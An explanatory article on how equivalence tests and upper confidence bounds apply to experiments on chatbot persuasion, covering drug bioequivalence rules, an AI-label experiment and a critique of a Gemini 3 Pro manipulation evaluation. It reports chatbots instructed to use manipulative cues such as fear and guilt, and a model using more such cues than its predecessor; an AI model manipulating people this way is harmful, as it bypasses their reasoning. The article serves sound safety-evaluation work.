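# Equivalence tests and upper bounds on how much AI systems persuade people

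## What a null result in a persuasion experiment can and cannot show

Equivalence tests and upper confidence bounds are statistical methods for showing that an effect, if any, is smaller than a stated limit. Medical researchers use equivalence tests to show that a new treatment works about as well as an established one. The same methods can be applied to experiments on how much chatbots change what people believe and do. Some of these experiments end in a null result, meaning that the data do not rule out an effect of zero. An experiment that is too small or measures the wrong thing can produce a null result even when the chatbot has a real effect, so developers and readers who take a null result as evidence that the chatbot is safe may be wrong.

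### How the experiments work

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran one of the largest sets of these experiments, with 76,977 adults in the UK. Each participant rated a few statements about one political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned participants either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular stance or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted about seven turns and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, everyone rated the same statements again. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, adjusted for each person's initial ratings. It averaged 9.4 points across the conditions the researchers tried.

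Random assignment makes the two groups alike except for chance differences, so the researchers can attribute a difference in final ratings to the chatbot. People's answers also shift a little when they face the same question twice, and comparing against the control group accounts for that drift. The first rating mainly makes the comparison more precise. Someone who starts at 80 will usually finish near 80, and removing that predictable part reduces the noise.

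The meaning of a null result depends a good deal on the comparator, the condition against which researchers measure the chatbot. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had their control group chat with an AI about a neutral topic, which separates the effect of the persuasive content from that of talking to a machine. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had their control group flip over information cards that favoured one side. Their study therefore measures how much more a chatbot influences people than one-sided text does. A null result in that design could occur even if both the chatbot and the cards influenced people strongly.

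### Persuasion and manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues use "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. They call it manipulation when it works by bypassing or weakening the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reserves "persuasion" for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and contrasts it with manipulation. The broad sense fits the experiments better, because a rating that moves from 40 to 55 doesn't show how the chatbot moved it.

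Experiments need to measure how a chatbot tries to influence people separately from whether their beliefs change. Akbulut and colleagues used a second language model to look for manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in a chatbot's replies on public policy. When they told the chatbot to use such cues, 30.3% of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it a goal without that instruction. Yet they found no significant difference between the two versions in how often participants changed their beliefs about policy. A null result on belief would not rule out attempts at manipulation, since the chatbot may have tried and failed. A large effect would not show that it manipulated anyone either, because it may have offered good arguments.

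### The statistics, with examples

The standard deviation (SD) measures how spread out participants' answers are. Dividing an effect by the SD expresses it in SD units, so that effects measured on different scales can be compared. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 UK adults in which revealing a chatbot's persuasive instructions cut its influence by 6.77 points on a 0–100 scale. That was 0.25 SD, so one SD was about 27 points. The same disclosure raised people's awareness of the persuasion attempt by 0.71 points on a 7-point scale, which was 0.49 SD, nearly twice the first effect in SD units.

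The standard error measures how much an estimate would typically vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. For the difference between two equal groups of n people, it is roughly SD × √(2/n), where SD is the standard deviation within each group. In a hypothetical experiment with 500 people per group and an SD of 27 points, the standard error is about 1.7 points. Halving it would require four times as many people.

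Suppose the chatbot group in this experiment finishes 3 points higher than the control group. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from −0.3 to +6.3 points. If researchers computed such intervals in many sound experiments, 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that 95% is not the probability that this particular interval contains the true effect.

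The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero and every other assumption in the analysis held. In the invented experiment it is 0.08. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at most 0.05, which in a simple comparison like this one means that the 95% interval excludes zero. So this is a null result, even though the estimate is 3 points and the data are compatible with effects of 5 or 6 points.

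A false positive, or type I error, is finding an effect where none exists. With a significance threshold of 0.05, this happens in about 5 of every 100 experiments on chatbots with no effect. A false negative, or type II error, is missing a real effect. Power is the probability of detecting a true effect of a given size. If the chatbot moves people by 3 points, the experiment with 500 people per group has power of about 42%, so it would miss the effect about 58% of the time. With 2,000 per group, the power is about 94%.

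For yes-or-no outcomes, many researchers report an odds ratio. In the policy experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, some participants faced a chatbot that argued against their initial view without instructions to manipulate. Of these, 232 changed sides and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. Among people who read opposing cards, 174 changed sides and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 2.35, where 1 would mean no difference. This ratio can sound more dramatic than the difference in percentages, since 46% of the chatbot group changed sides, compared with 31% of the card group.

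### Two null results that mean different things

Two teams could test the same chatbot and both get p-values above 0.05, with a 95% interval of −1 to +1 points for Team A and −8 to +12 for Team B. If the standard deviation is 27 points and neither team adjusts for starting attitudes, Team A must have recruited about 5,600 people per group and Team B about 56.

Team A's result is reassuring for anyone who regards a 2-point shift as harmless, because effects much beyond 1 point in either direction fit its data poorly. Team B has learned very little, because its interval includes 9.4 points, the average effect of the chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues deliberately set to persuade people in 2025. An experiment as small as Team B's would miss an effect of that size slightly more often than it would find it.

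Schmidt (2025), in *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis*, makes the same point with two hazard ratios, which compare how fast an event occurs in two groups of patients. One is 0.86 with an interval from 0.39 to 1.91, and the other is 1.00 with an interval from 0.99 to 1.01, yet both have a p-value of 0.71. The first is close to a real result from a trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban. The researchers concluded that the drug brought "no increase" in brain or fatal bleeding for one group of patients, but their interval reached 1.87, so the data were compatible with an 87% higher rate of such bleeding.

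Treating a non-significant result as evidence of no effect is an old and very common mistake. Altman (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, described a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had called for 1,800. The investigators declared the treatments equally effective, even though the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. The mistake is also common in psychology, where many of the methods of persuasion research come from. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read 599 articles that discussed a non-significant finding. They estimated that between 76% and 85% of such articles treat the finding as showing no effect.

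In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, participants could give up part of a bonus for a trial of a food supplement. About 10% did so in both the group that read cards and the group that talked to a chatbot with no instructions to manipulate. The difference was far from significant (adjusted p = 0.994), but the odds ratio of 1.02 had an interval from 0.77 to 1.36. At the top of that range, nearly 13% of the chatbot group would buy the trial instead of just under 10%. Whether that difference matters depends on what the chatbot is selling and to how many people.

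Even specialists in AI persuasion can overstate a null result. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether the chatbots that shifted attitudes most also got the most people to sign a petition. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation was 0.05 (p = 0.85). With so few combinations, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.47 to 0.55, so a moderate correlation in either direction is still quite possible. In a heading, they call the two kinds of change uncorrelated, but in the abstract they more carefully report only "no evidence of a correlation".

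Several null results are not necessarily more reassuring than one. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies that each have a p-value of 0.10. None is significant, but the standard formula for combining them gives a p-value of 0.01, which is fairly strong evidence against the hypothesis of no effect. Calculating a study's power to detect the effect it observed doesn't help either. Schmidt shows that this figure is only the p-value in another form. It is 7% for both of the hazard ratios above, even though one is precise and the other is too imprecise to be useful.

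Reporting confidence intervals helps because people who see them make fewer definite claims that an effect is present or absent, according to the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*. But they still tend to be too sure that the interval contains the true effect.

### Reversing the burden of proof

In an ordinary significance test, researchers presume that the chatbot has no effect until the data show otherwise. The 5% threshold limits the chance of a false alarm about a harmless chatbot, which toxicologists call the producer's risk because the product's maker bears the consequences. It does not limit the consumer's risk, which is the chance of declaring a harmful product safe. A company that wants a null result therefore has an incentive to recruit few participants, since a small study is more likely to miss a real effect.

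An assurance test starts from the opposite presumption, that the effect is at least as large as some harmful amount, called the margin. Researchers clear the chatbot only if the data are incompatible with an effect that large. The 5% now limits the chance of clearing a chatbot whose effect does reach the margin. Medical researchers face the same choice between presumptions when they want to show that a drug does not impair cognition. *Assessment of cognitive safety in clinical drug development* explains that this is a very different question from whether the drug works.

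Suppose Team B, with 56 people per group, tests a chatbot that moves people by 5 points. An ordinary test will produce a null result about 83% of the time, but the chatbot will pass an assurance test with a margin of 5 points only 5% of the time. However, a chatbot with no effect would pass Team B's assurance test only about one time in four, so its maker has a reason to pay for a bigger experiment.

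Reversing the burden also separates whether an effect exists from whether it matters. Schmidt supposes that doctors would tolerate a hazard ratio for bleeding of up to 1.25. A result of 1.15 with an interval from 1.06 to 1.24 would then show a real but acceptable increase in risk. The actual rivaroxaban result would fail because its interval extends to 1.87. An equivalence test uses the same logic to rule out large decreases as well as large increases.

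Anyone who claims that a chatbot's persuasion effect is too small to matter needs to set a margin, the smallest effect they would care about, before seeing the data. Murphy and colleagues report that none of the articles they examined stated one.

To make the claim, researchers also need an upper confidence bound to compare with the margin. This bound is the largest effect still compatible with the data at a stated error rate. For a one-sided 95% bound, they add 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, which gives about 0.8 points for Team A and 10.4 for Team B. If the margin is 2 points, only Team A can make the claim.

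Finally, the experiment must have been able to detect the effect, which medical statisticians call assay sensitivity and which calculations alone cannot establish. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, warns that poor delivery of a treatment obscures real differences, so researchers who hope to find no difference could benefit from running a trial badly. In a persuasion experiment, participants might skim the messages, or the model might argue less persuasively than it could. With enough participants, such an experiment would give a narrow interval around zero and an upper bound below almost any margin.

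A null result can also come from the choice of outcome to measure. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies in 2026, the weakest moved support for a petition by 0.02 SD, and some had no significant effect on attitudes. But all eight raised the share of people who signed by at least 16 percentage points.

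## How generic drugs are certified, and the same test applied to chatbot labels

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine. Before selling one, a company has to show regulators that the copy puts about as much of the drug into the bloodstream as the original does. Regulators at first accepted a non-significant difference as proof if the study had adequate statistical power. They later replaced that rule with an equivalence test.

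### Why regulators abandoned the old rule

A copy of a drug may need testing even if it has the same active molecule. Senn (2001), in *Statistical issues in bioequivalence*, notes that chemistry suggests otherwise but that pharmacology has produced many surprises. In the early 1970s there were reports of poisoning with digoxin, a heart drug. According to *Bioequivalence*, one British company had changed its manufacturing process and unintentionally increased the amount of digoxin that patients absorbed from its tablets.

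Today, 18 to 60 healthy volunteers typically take both the copy and the original, as *Statistical and regulatory considerations in assessments of interchangeability of biological drug products* describes. Half take the copy first and half take the original first, and they all wait until the first product has left their bodies before taking the second. Researchers draw blood several times after each dose, then compare the two products on total exposure to the drug and its peak concentration.

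Schuirmann (1987), a statistician at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), examined how companies had been analysing such data in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*. Under the old rule, the "power approach", a company first ran an ordinary significance test, and the copy failed if the difference was significant. Otherwise, the company estimated its study's power to detect a difference large enough to matter, commonly 20%, and the copy passed if that estimate was at least 80%.

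The power requirement excluded very small studies, like the hypothetical Team B's with 56 people per group. But the rule could also pass a less precise study and fail a more precise one. In Schuirmann's example, differences of up to 20 units are acceptable, and a study the size of a 12-volunteer trial finds a difference of 10. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is just high enough, so the copy passes, even though the 95% interval of −3.4 to 23.4 extends beyond the limit. If the standard error is 2, the difference is significant and the copy fails, even though the interval of about 5.5 to 14.5 is entirely within the limit.

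The rule also did not keep the risk of a wrong approval at a known level. Some users thought this risk was 5%, the significance threshold, and others thought it was 20%, the false-negative rate the rule allowed. Schuirmann calculated that a copy exactly on the limit could pass up to 6% of the time in a study with 12 volunteers, and up to about 12% of the time with roughly 100. In very precise studies the risk fell almost to zero, but acceptable copies then failed too, because even small differences became statistically significant. The rule therefore gave companies a reason to recruit just enough people to reach 80% power.

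The FDA recommended a different procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), in guidance that it issued in July 1992 and updated in *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001). The agency's Division of Bioequivalence explained in a text reproduced in *General Guidances* that standard methods based on a null hypothesis of no difference are not appropriate for assessing bioequivalence.

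Under the new rule, the company calculates a 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the copy's average to the original's, and the whole interval must lie between 80% and 125%. Analysts work with logarithms, and on that scale the two limits are equally far from 100%, since 1 divided by 0.8 is 1.25.

A generic that averaged 80% of the original would almost certainly fail, because part of its interval would fall below the limit. People sometimes misread the rule as allowing generics to be 20% weaker. A copy that averaged 93% would pass with an interval of 85% to 102% but fail with one of 78% to 111%. For drugs where small differences in blood concentration can be dangerous, many agencies recommend limits of 90% to 111%, according to *Generic orphan drug substitution*.

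### How the two tests work

Let δ be the true difference between two groups, d the difference that researchers observe, SE its standard error and Δ the margin. TOST begins with two null hypotheses, each of which states that the difference is large enough to matter:

- Lower null hypothesis: δ ≤ −Δ
- Upper null hypothesis: δ ≥ +Δ

Researchers calculate one test statistic for each:

- t(lower) = (d + Δ) / SE
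- t(upper) = (d − Δ) / SE

In a large study, they reject the lower hypothesis if t(lower) is at least 1.645 and the upper one if t(upper) is at most −1.645. In small studies the cut-off is somewhat larger and comes from the t distribution. If they reject both, they conclude that δ lies between −Δ and +Δ.

The first condition, (d + Δ) / SE ≥ 1.645, rearranges to d − 1.645 × SE ≥ −Δ, and the second rearranges to d + 1.645 × SE ≤ Δ. The left-hand sides are the two ends of the 90% confidence interval, so a study passes exactly when that interval fits inside the margin from −Δ to Δ. The upper end is also the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound.

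The interval is 90% even though the error rate is 5%, because a true difference cannot be too large in both directions at once. If the difference is exactly +Δ, researchers can wrongly declare equivalence only by rejecting the upper hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. For the same reason, they don't need to correct for running two tests. They usually report only the larger of the two p-values, because if that one is small enough, the other is too.

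Both one-sided tests have to succeed separately. Schuirmann compared TOST with a method by the statisticians Hauck and Anderson, which calculates its p-value as the difference between the two one-sided p-values. Suppose a study is so imprecise that these are 0.44 and 0.40. The study can't rule out a large difference in either direction, yet Hauck and Anderson's method gives a p-value of 0.04, which counts as equivalence. Schuirmann objected that "there is such a thing as an inadequate study" and that such a study should have no chance of passing.

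When a TOST fails, Schuirmann says that the study has not shown the two products to be equivalent, and that a further study of the same products might. The failure does not show that the products differ.

European regulators are stricter about clinical trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which was open for comment until May 2026, calls for a 95% interval inside the margin. This cuts the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence to 2.5%. Readers of an equivalence claim therefore need to know which interval the researchers used as well as the margin.

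### From pharmacology to psychology

Psychologists were slow to adopt equivalence testing. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) thought earlier attempts to introduce it had failed partly because psychologists lacked easy software and guidance on setting margins. He released a spreadsheet and an R package, and explained how to express margins in standard deviations, since psychologists use many different scales.

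One of his examples is the claim that seeing organic food makes people judge others more harshly. The original study had 21 people per group and found an effect of 0.81 SD. A replication with 184 people found average judgements of 5.25 in the control group and 5.22 in the organic food group, on a 7-point scale. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two test statistics are 3.14 and −2.69, and the larger p-value is 0.004. The replication therefore ruled out effects larger than about 0.4 points in either direction.

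Lakens recommends reading TOST alongside the ordinary significance test. If a study can reject neither an effect of zero nor one as large as the margin, he calls the result undetermined. This may happen with a study like Team B's.

### When only one direction is harmful

A generic that delivers too much of a drug can be as dangerous as one that delivers too little, so regulators test both limits. Many safety claims concern only one limit. For example, the EMA describes "non-inferior safety" as showing that a treatment does not raise the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount, so researchers don't have to rule out that it lowers the risk.

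For a claim of this kind, they drop the lower null hypothesis and test only the upper one, δ ≥ +Δ. This is the assurance test that Team B faced. Medical researchers call it a non-inferiority test. The name makes more sense for drug benefits, where the aim is to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. The test could support a claim that a chatbot moves people towards a particular political position by less than 5 points.

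A harmless system is more likely to pass the one-sided test than TOST. With 500 people per group, a standard deviation of 27 points and a margin of 5 points, a chatbot with no effect would pass TOST about 80% of the time and the one-sided test about 90% of the time.

However, a chatbot that pushed people 10 points the other way would also pass a one-sided test. That may be acceptable for a campaign bot that argues for one side, because a backlash would mostly hurt the campaign. For a general assistant that answers questions about an election, a shift towards either party could be harmful, so the two-sided test fits better.

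### Where medical margins come from

A company often can't compare a new drug with a placebo, because withholding an effective treatment would be unethical. It may instead compare the new drug with an existing one and try to show that it is not worse by more than a set margin. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), which regulators from Europe, Japan and the United States agreed on, limits this margin to the smallest benefit that the existing drug would reliably show over a placebo, because a drug that did nothing could pass with a larger one.

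In an EMA example, earlier trials put the existing drug's advantage over a placebo at 10 to 16 points, with 95% confidence. The company uses the lower figure, 10, to be cautious. With a margin of 10, the company could show only that the new drug was better than a placebo, so it picks a smaller margin, such as 4. If the new drug is at most 4 points worse than the existing one, it keeps at least 6 of those 10 points, or 60% of the benefit.

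This reasoning depends on what EMA calls the constancy assumption, that the existing drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones. The assumption can fail if patients or standards of care have changed. In some conditions, such as depression and anxiety, effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. FDA concludes that unless the existing drug has a reliable minimum benefit, a finding of non-inferiority provides little evidence about whether a new drug works.

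Safety margins have to come from a judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable, because they can't come from past benefits in this way. Anyone who wants to certify a chatbot has to make the same judgement. Schuirmann insisted that it be made by experts in the subject and "not by the statistician!" The EMA strongly discourages companies from choosing or changing a margin after the trial, because they can rarely prove that the data did not influence their choice.

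### Why a badly run study is more likely to pass

As Axelsson warned, careless work can hide a real difference between treatments, which helps a company that hopes to find none. Regulators therefore want evidence that a trial could have detected such a difference, a property called assay sensitivity.

The FDA lists several reasons a trial can fail to detect a drug's real effect. Patients may not take the drug, may take other medicines that mask its effect, or may be people who would have recovered anyway. Similarly, a persuasion experiment can miss a real effect if some participants already agree so strongly with the chatbot's position that their ratings cannot rise.

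Suppose that a chatbot moves attentive readers by 6 points and that the margin is 5. Researchers recruit 2,000 people per group, but half of those who talk to the chatbot ignore what it writes, so the average effect in the experiment is 3 points. With a standard deviation of 27 points, the chatbot would pass TOST about 76% of the time, compared with about once in 400 experiments if everyone had paid attention. If half still ignored it but each group had 8,000 people, the chatbot would pass almost every time, because the larger experiment would measure the diluted effect more precisely.

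Some kinds of carelessness make a study less likely to pass. FDA notes that some errors, such as poor measurement technique, mainly add random noise, which widens the confidence interval. With 2,000 people per group and a margin of 2 points, a chatbot with no effect would pass TOST about half the time if the standard deviation were 27. If noisy ratings raised the standard deviation to 40, the 90% interval would extend more than 2 points on either side of the estimate, so no result could pass.

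That protection weakens if researchers state the margin in standard deviations. A margin of 0.15 standard deviations is about 4 points when the standard deviation is 27 but 6 points when it is 40. Noisy measurement would then widen the margin as well as the interval. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the margin in points before the experiment.

FDA suggests a three-arm trial as a way to show that a study could have detected an effect. The trial compares the new treatment with a placebo and with a positive control, a treatment already known to work. If the positive control beats the placebo, the trial could detect at least that effect. If it doesn't, a null result for the new treatment is hard to interpret.

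The FDA applies this explicitly to safety claims. To show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect, a company should ordinarily include in the study a treatment that does cause it. Sometimes the company can instead cite earlier studies of the same design that detected the side effect. For a chatbot, the positive control might be a version given the kind of instructions to persuade that shifted people's views in earlier experiments.

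EMA also expects the positive control's effect to be similar in size to its effect in previous trials. If a persuasive chatbot moved people by 9 points in earlier work but only 3 in a new experiment, the new effect might still differ significantly from zero. But the new experiment would probably be diluting effects by about two thirds, and any upper bound from it would be too low.

### Testing whether an AI label reduces persuasion

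Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. In the week before the rule took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested whether a label saying so makes a chatbot less persuasive. They used TOST, citing Schuirmann's paper and a later one by Lakens and two colleagues (2018).

All 1,500 participants talked with the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. A control group of 509 people saw an ordinary chat window. Another 494 first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge, and a banner repeated the message throughout the conversation. The remaining 497 saw the same badge and a warning that the chatbot had been told to change their opinion and conceal that goal, and their card quoted the instructions.

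Average support for the policy rose by 12.6 points in the control group, 13.1 points with the AI label and 6.3 points when the card also disclosed the chatbot's intent. Everyone, including the control group, had a persuasive conversation, so the experiment measures the effect of each disclosure rather than the persuasive effect of the chatbot.

For the AI label, the estimated difference was 0.06 points, with a standard error of 1.23. The estimate is smaller than the gap between 12.6 and 13.1 because it adjusts for the first rating. The labelled group happened to start about 1.7 points lower, and people who start lower tend to rise further. Without the adjustment, the standard error would have been about 1.7 points, and reducing it to 1.23 would have required nearly twice as many participants.

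Before collecting data, the researchers set a margin of ±3.7 points, or 0.15 SD according to their pilot study. The two test statistics are (0.06 + 3.7) / 1.23 = 3.06 and (0.06 − 3.7) / 1.23 = −2.96. Both are well past 1.645 in absolute value, and the larger p-value is 0.002. The 90% interval, from −1.97 to 2.08, lies within the margin, so the label passed. It also passed on two other outcomes, how warmly people felt towards the chatbot and how manipulative they found it.

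| Effect of the AI label on | Margin | Estimate | 90% interval | Smallest margin that would pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the policy (0–100) | ±3.7 | 0.06 | −1.97 to 2.08 | ±2.1 |
| Warmth towards the chatbot (0–100) | ±5.2 | 1.35 | −0.96 to 3.65 | ±3.65 |
| Perceived manipulation (1–7) | ±0.4 | 0.05 | −0.13 to 0.22 | ±0.22 |

The attitude result would also pass with a margin of ±3 points but narrowly fail at ±2. It also meets the EMA's stricter standard, since the 95% interval runs from about −2.4 to 2.5.

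The old power approach would have been more lenient here. The experiment had about 85% power to detect a difference of 3.7 points, so the researchers could have declared equivalence with any estimate up to about 2.4 points in either direction. Under TOST, the limit was about 1.7 points.

Still, ±3.7 points is a wide margin for this question. The unlabelled chatbot moved people by 12.6 points, so a label that prevented 3.7 points would have removed 29% of the shift. Many regulators would consider such a label useful, yet its effect would be at the edge of what the researchers had agreed to call equivalent. The data support a tighter bound than the margin, because the lower end of the 90% interval suggests that the label prevented at most about 2 points, or 16% of the shift.

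The conclusion is also weaker for parts of the sample. The researchers split the 60 policies into those on which they expected people to be more persuadable and those on which they expected them to be less so. The label had no significant effect in either half (p = 0.66 and p = 0.50). But those p-values imply 90% intervals of roughly −3.8 to 2.2 and −1.6 to 3.8, so neither half is large enough to pass at ±3.7 by itself.

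### Whether the experiment could have detected a useful label

The group that learned of the chatbot's intent served as a kind of positive control. Its effect was 6.8 points, with a 95% interval from 4.4 to 9.2, entirely beyond the margin, so the experiment could detect a disclosure that worked. The researchers also had good reason to expect persuasion, since they took their policies and persuasive instructions from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

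To guard against inattention, they turned away 56 people who gave incoherent answers to an open question and 53 who failed two attention checks, all before assigning anyone to a group. Participants who saw a card had to stay on that page for at least 10 seconds. Afterwards, 97.8% of the people in the label group remembered the label.

The intent disclosure was less memorable, and only 79.1% of the people who saw it recalled it correctly. In an additional analysis, the researchers estimated that the disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.7 points across everyone who received it, compared with the label alone, but by 8.6 points among people who recalled it because they had received it. The second estimate assumes that the disclosure had no effect on people who did not remember it, which may not be quite true. If it is roughly right, inattention reduced the measured effect by more than a fifth,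 even in a carefully run study.

Participants who let an AI answer for them are now another source of dilution in online experiments. A detection tool flagged 92 of the 1,500 people as having written some or all of their text with AI. Removing them increased the estimated effect of the intent disclosure from 6.8 to 7.2 points. This is about the increase we would expect if the disclosure had no effect on those 92 people, though a change this small could easily be due to chance. The AI label still passed TOST, with an interval of −2.1 to 2.2.

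Equivalence is bad news here because the chatbot was highly persuasive and the label that regulators rely on gave people little or no protection on average. When developers test a chatbot's influence, they usually hope to find equivalence because it suggests that the chatbot is harmless.

The label probably failed because it told people something they already knew. In the control group, which saw no label, 98% said they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% remembered seeing a label. The result therefore applies to conversations in which the chatbot is easy to recognise. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr leave open whether labels help in social media feeds, where people may not otherwise know that an AI produced what they are reading.

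## The Gemini 3 Pro safety report: a non-significant difference used as reassurance

Google DeepMind tests its most capable Gemini models for abilities that could lead to severe harm. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to a list that already included cyberattacks and biological weapons (Google DeepMind, 2025). Two months later, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (Google DeepMind, 2025) described an experiment with 610 people and concluded that the new model had not reached the dangerous level. Part of its reassurance was that the experiment had found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

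### How Google DeepMind tested the model

Google DeepMind uses the term critical capability level (CCL) for a level of capability it considers dangerous. A model reaches the CCL for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The company also sets alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches a CCL.

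If the evidence does not exclude that a model has reached a level, the company labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds safeguards accordingly. This rule puts the burden of proof in the same place as an assurance test does, and the company has used it. The company could not at first rule out that an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and only later analysis resolved the question.

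For the manipulation experiment, Google DeepMind recruited people in the UK through Prolific, a platform for online studies. In the adversarial condition, 421 participants talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion numerically before and after. The researchers also measured whether people were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition, and compared the chatbot with the flashcards using odds ratios.

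Both Gemini models beat the flashcards by a statistically significant amount on most measures. The two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind added that the results "did not near alert thresholds", but did not publish the thresholds.

Google DeepMind also counted manipulative cues in simulated conversations and in transcripts from the experiment. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it had instructions to persuade. The company wrote that it saw no evidence that the extra cues made the model more effective. That is reassuring only if the experiment would probably have detected an increase in effectiveness.

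### What 610 people could rule out

The precision of the comparison depends on how many people talked with each model, which the report leaves unclear. It gives a total of 610 people, but also describes the groups of 421 and 189 as the numbers "for each model". If 610 is the total for both models, they split the 421 people, with about 210 each. The comparison was more precise than this split implies if each model had its own 421, and less precise if some of the 421 talked with earlier versions of Gemini 3 Pro.

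If 210 people talked with each model and 30% of them changed sides, the standard error of the difference between the models is √(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 210), or about 4.5 percentage points. The 30% is an assumption, but in later experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, 31% of the people who read opposing cards on public policy changed sides.

If Gemini 3 Pro had raised the share from 30% to 35%, an experiment of this size would have detected the increase only about 20% of the time. It would have had 80% power only if the true increase were about 13 points or more. So the lack of evidence that more manipulative cues meant more influence is weak evidence that they didn't.

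An upper bound is more informative than power once the data are in. If the two models scored exactly the same, the one-sided 95% bound on the difference would be 1.645 × 4.5, or about 7 points. The data would still be compatible with Gemini 3 Pro changing the minds of 37% of people where its predecessor changed 30%, an odds ratio of about 1.4. Other assumptions give somewhat different figures:

| People per model | Share who change sides | Standard error (points) | Power to detect a 5-point rise | Upper bound if the models score equally (points) | Odds ratio at that bound |
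|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | 30% | 4.5 | 20% | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 421 | 30% | 3.2 | 34% | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 210 | 10% | 2.9 | 34% | 4.8 | 1.6 |
| 210 | 50% | 4.9 | 18% | 8.0 | 1.4 |

None of these versions of the experiment would usually detect a 5-point rise. The bounds also assume that the two models scored the same, which a non-significant difference doesn't establish. With 210 people per model, Gemini 3 Pro could have scored almost 9 points higher than its predecessor without the difference being significant. The upper bound would then be 16 or 17 points, or an odds ratio of about 2.

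The experiment had some assay sensitivity, since it detected both chatbots' advantage over the flashcards, but it could still have missed a smaller difference between the two chatbots.

### The comparison that the capability level calls for

Gemini 2.5 Pro is also an odd comparison for this purpose. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), "additional" harm means harm beyond what would occur without generative AI. The flashcards are the closest the experiment comes to that baseline, and Gemini 3 Pro clearly outperformed them.

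A comparison with an older model is reassuring only if the older model was harmless, and current systems can be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants, more than 11 times as many as Google DeepMind reported. The experiments compared AI systems with people including professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

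Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) gives the size of the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and the flashcards. The largest odds ratio on any measure of belief change was 3.6 for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If 30% of people changed sides after reading the flashcards, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that about 61% did so after talking with the chatbot.

That sounds substantial, but the capability level also requires severe harm in a high-stakes setting, and an odds ratio from an online experiment can't be converted directly into a measure of such harm. Google DeepMind presumably made some conversion of this kind when it set the alert threshold. If the threshold is an odds ratio against the flashcards, it must be above 3.6.

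A valid test would compare the upper bound, rather than the estimate, with the threshold. With 210 people in the chatbot group and 189 in the flashcard group, and again assuming that 30% of flashcard readers changed sides, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.21. The upper bound is then 3.6 × e^(1.645 × 0.21), or roughly 5.1. It would be 4.9 if 421 people had talked with the model, and 5.8 if only 10% of flashcard readers had changed sides.

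If the alert threshold were 8, Google DeepMind's conclusion would be well supported. If it were 4, the estimate would fall below the threshold, but the data could not rule out that the model had crossed it. The phrase "did not near" suggests a threshold well above 3.6, so the company may be right. The bound of about 5 is also probably a little too high, because the largest of several estimates tends to be inflated by chance.

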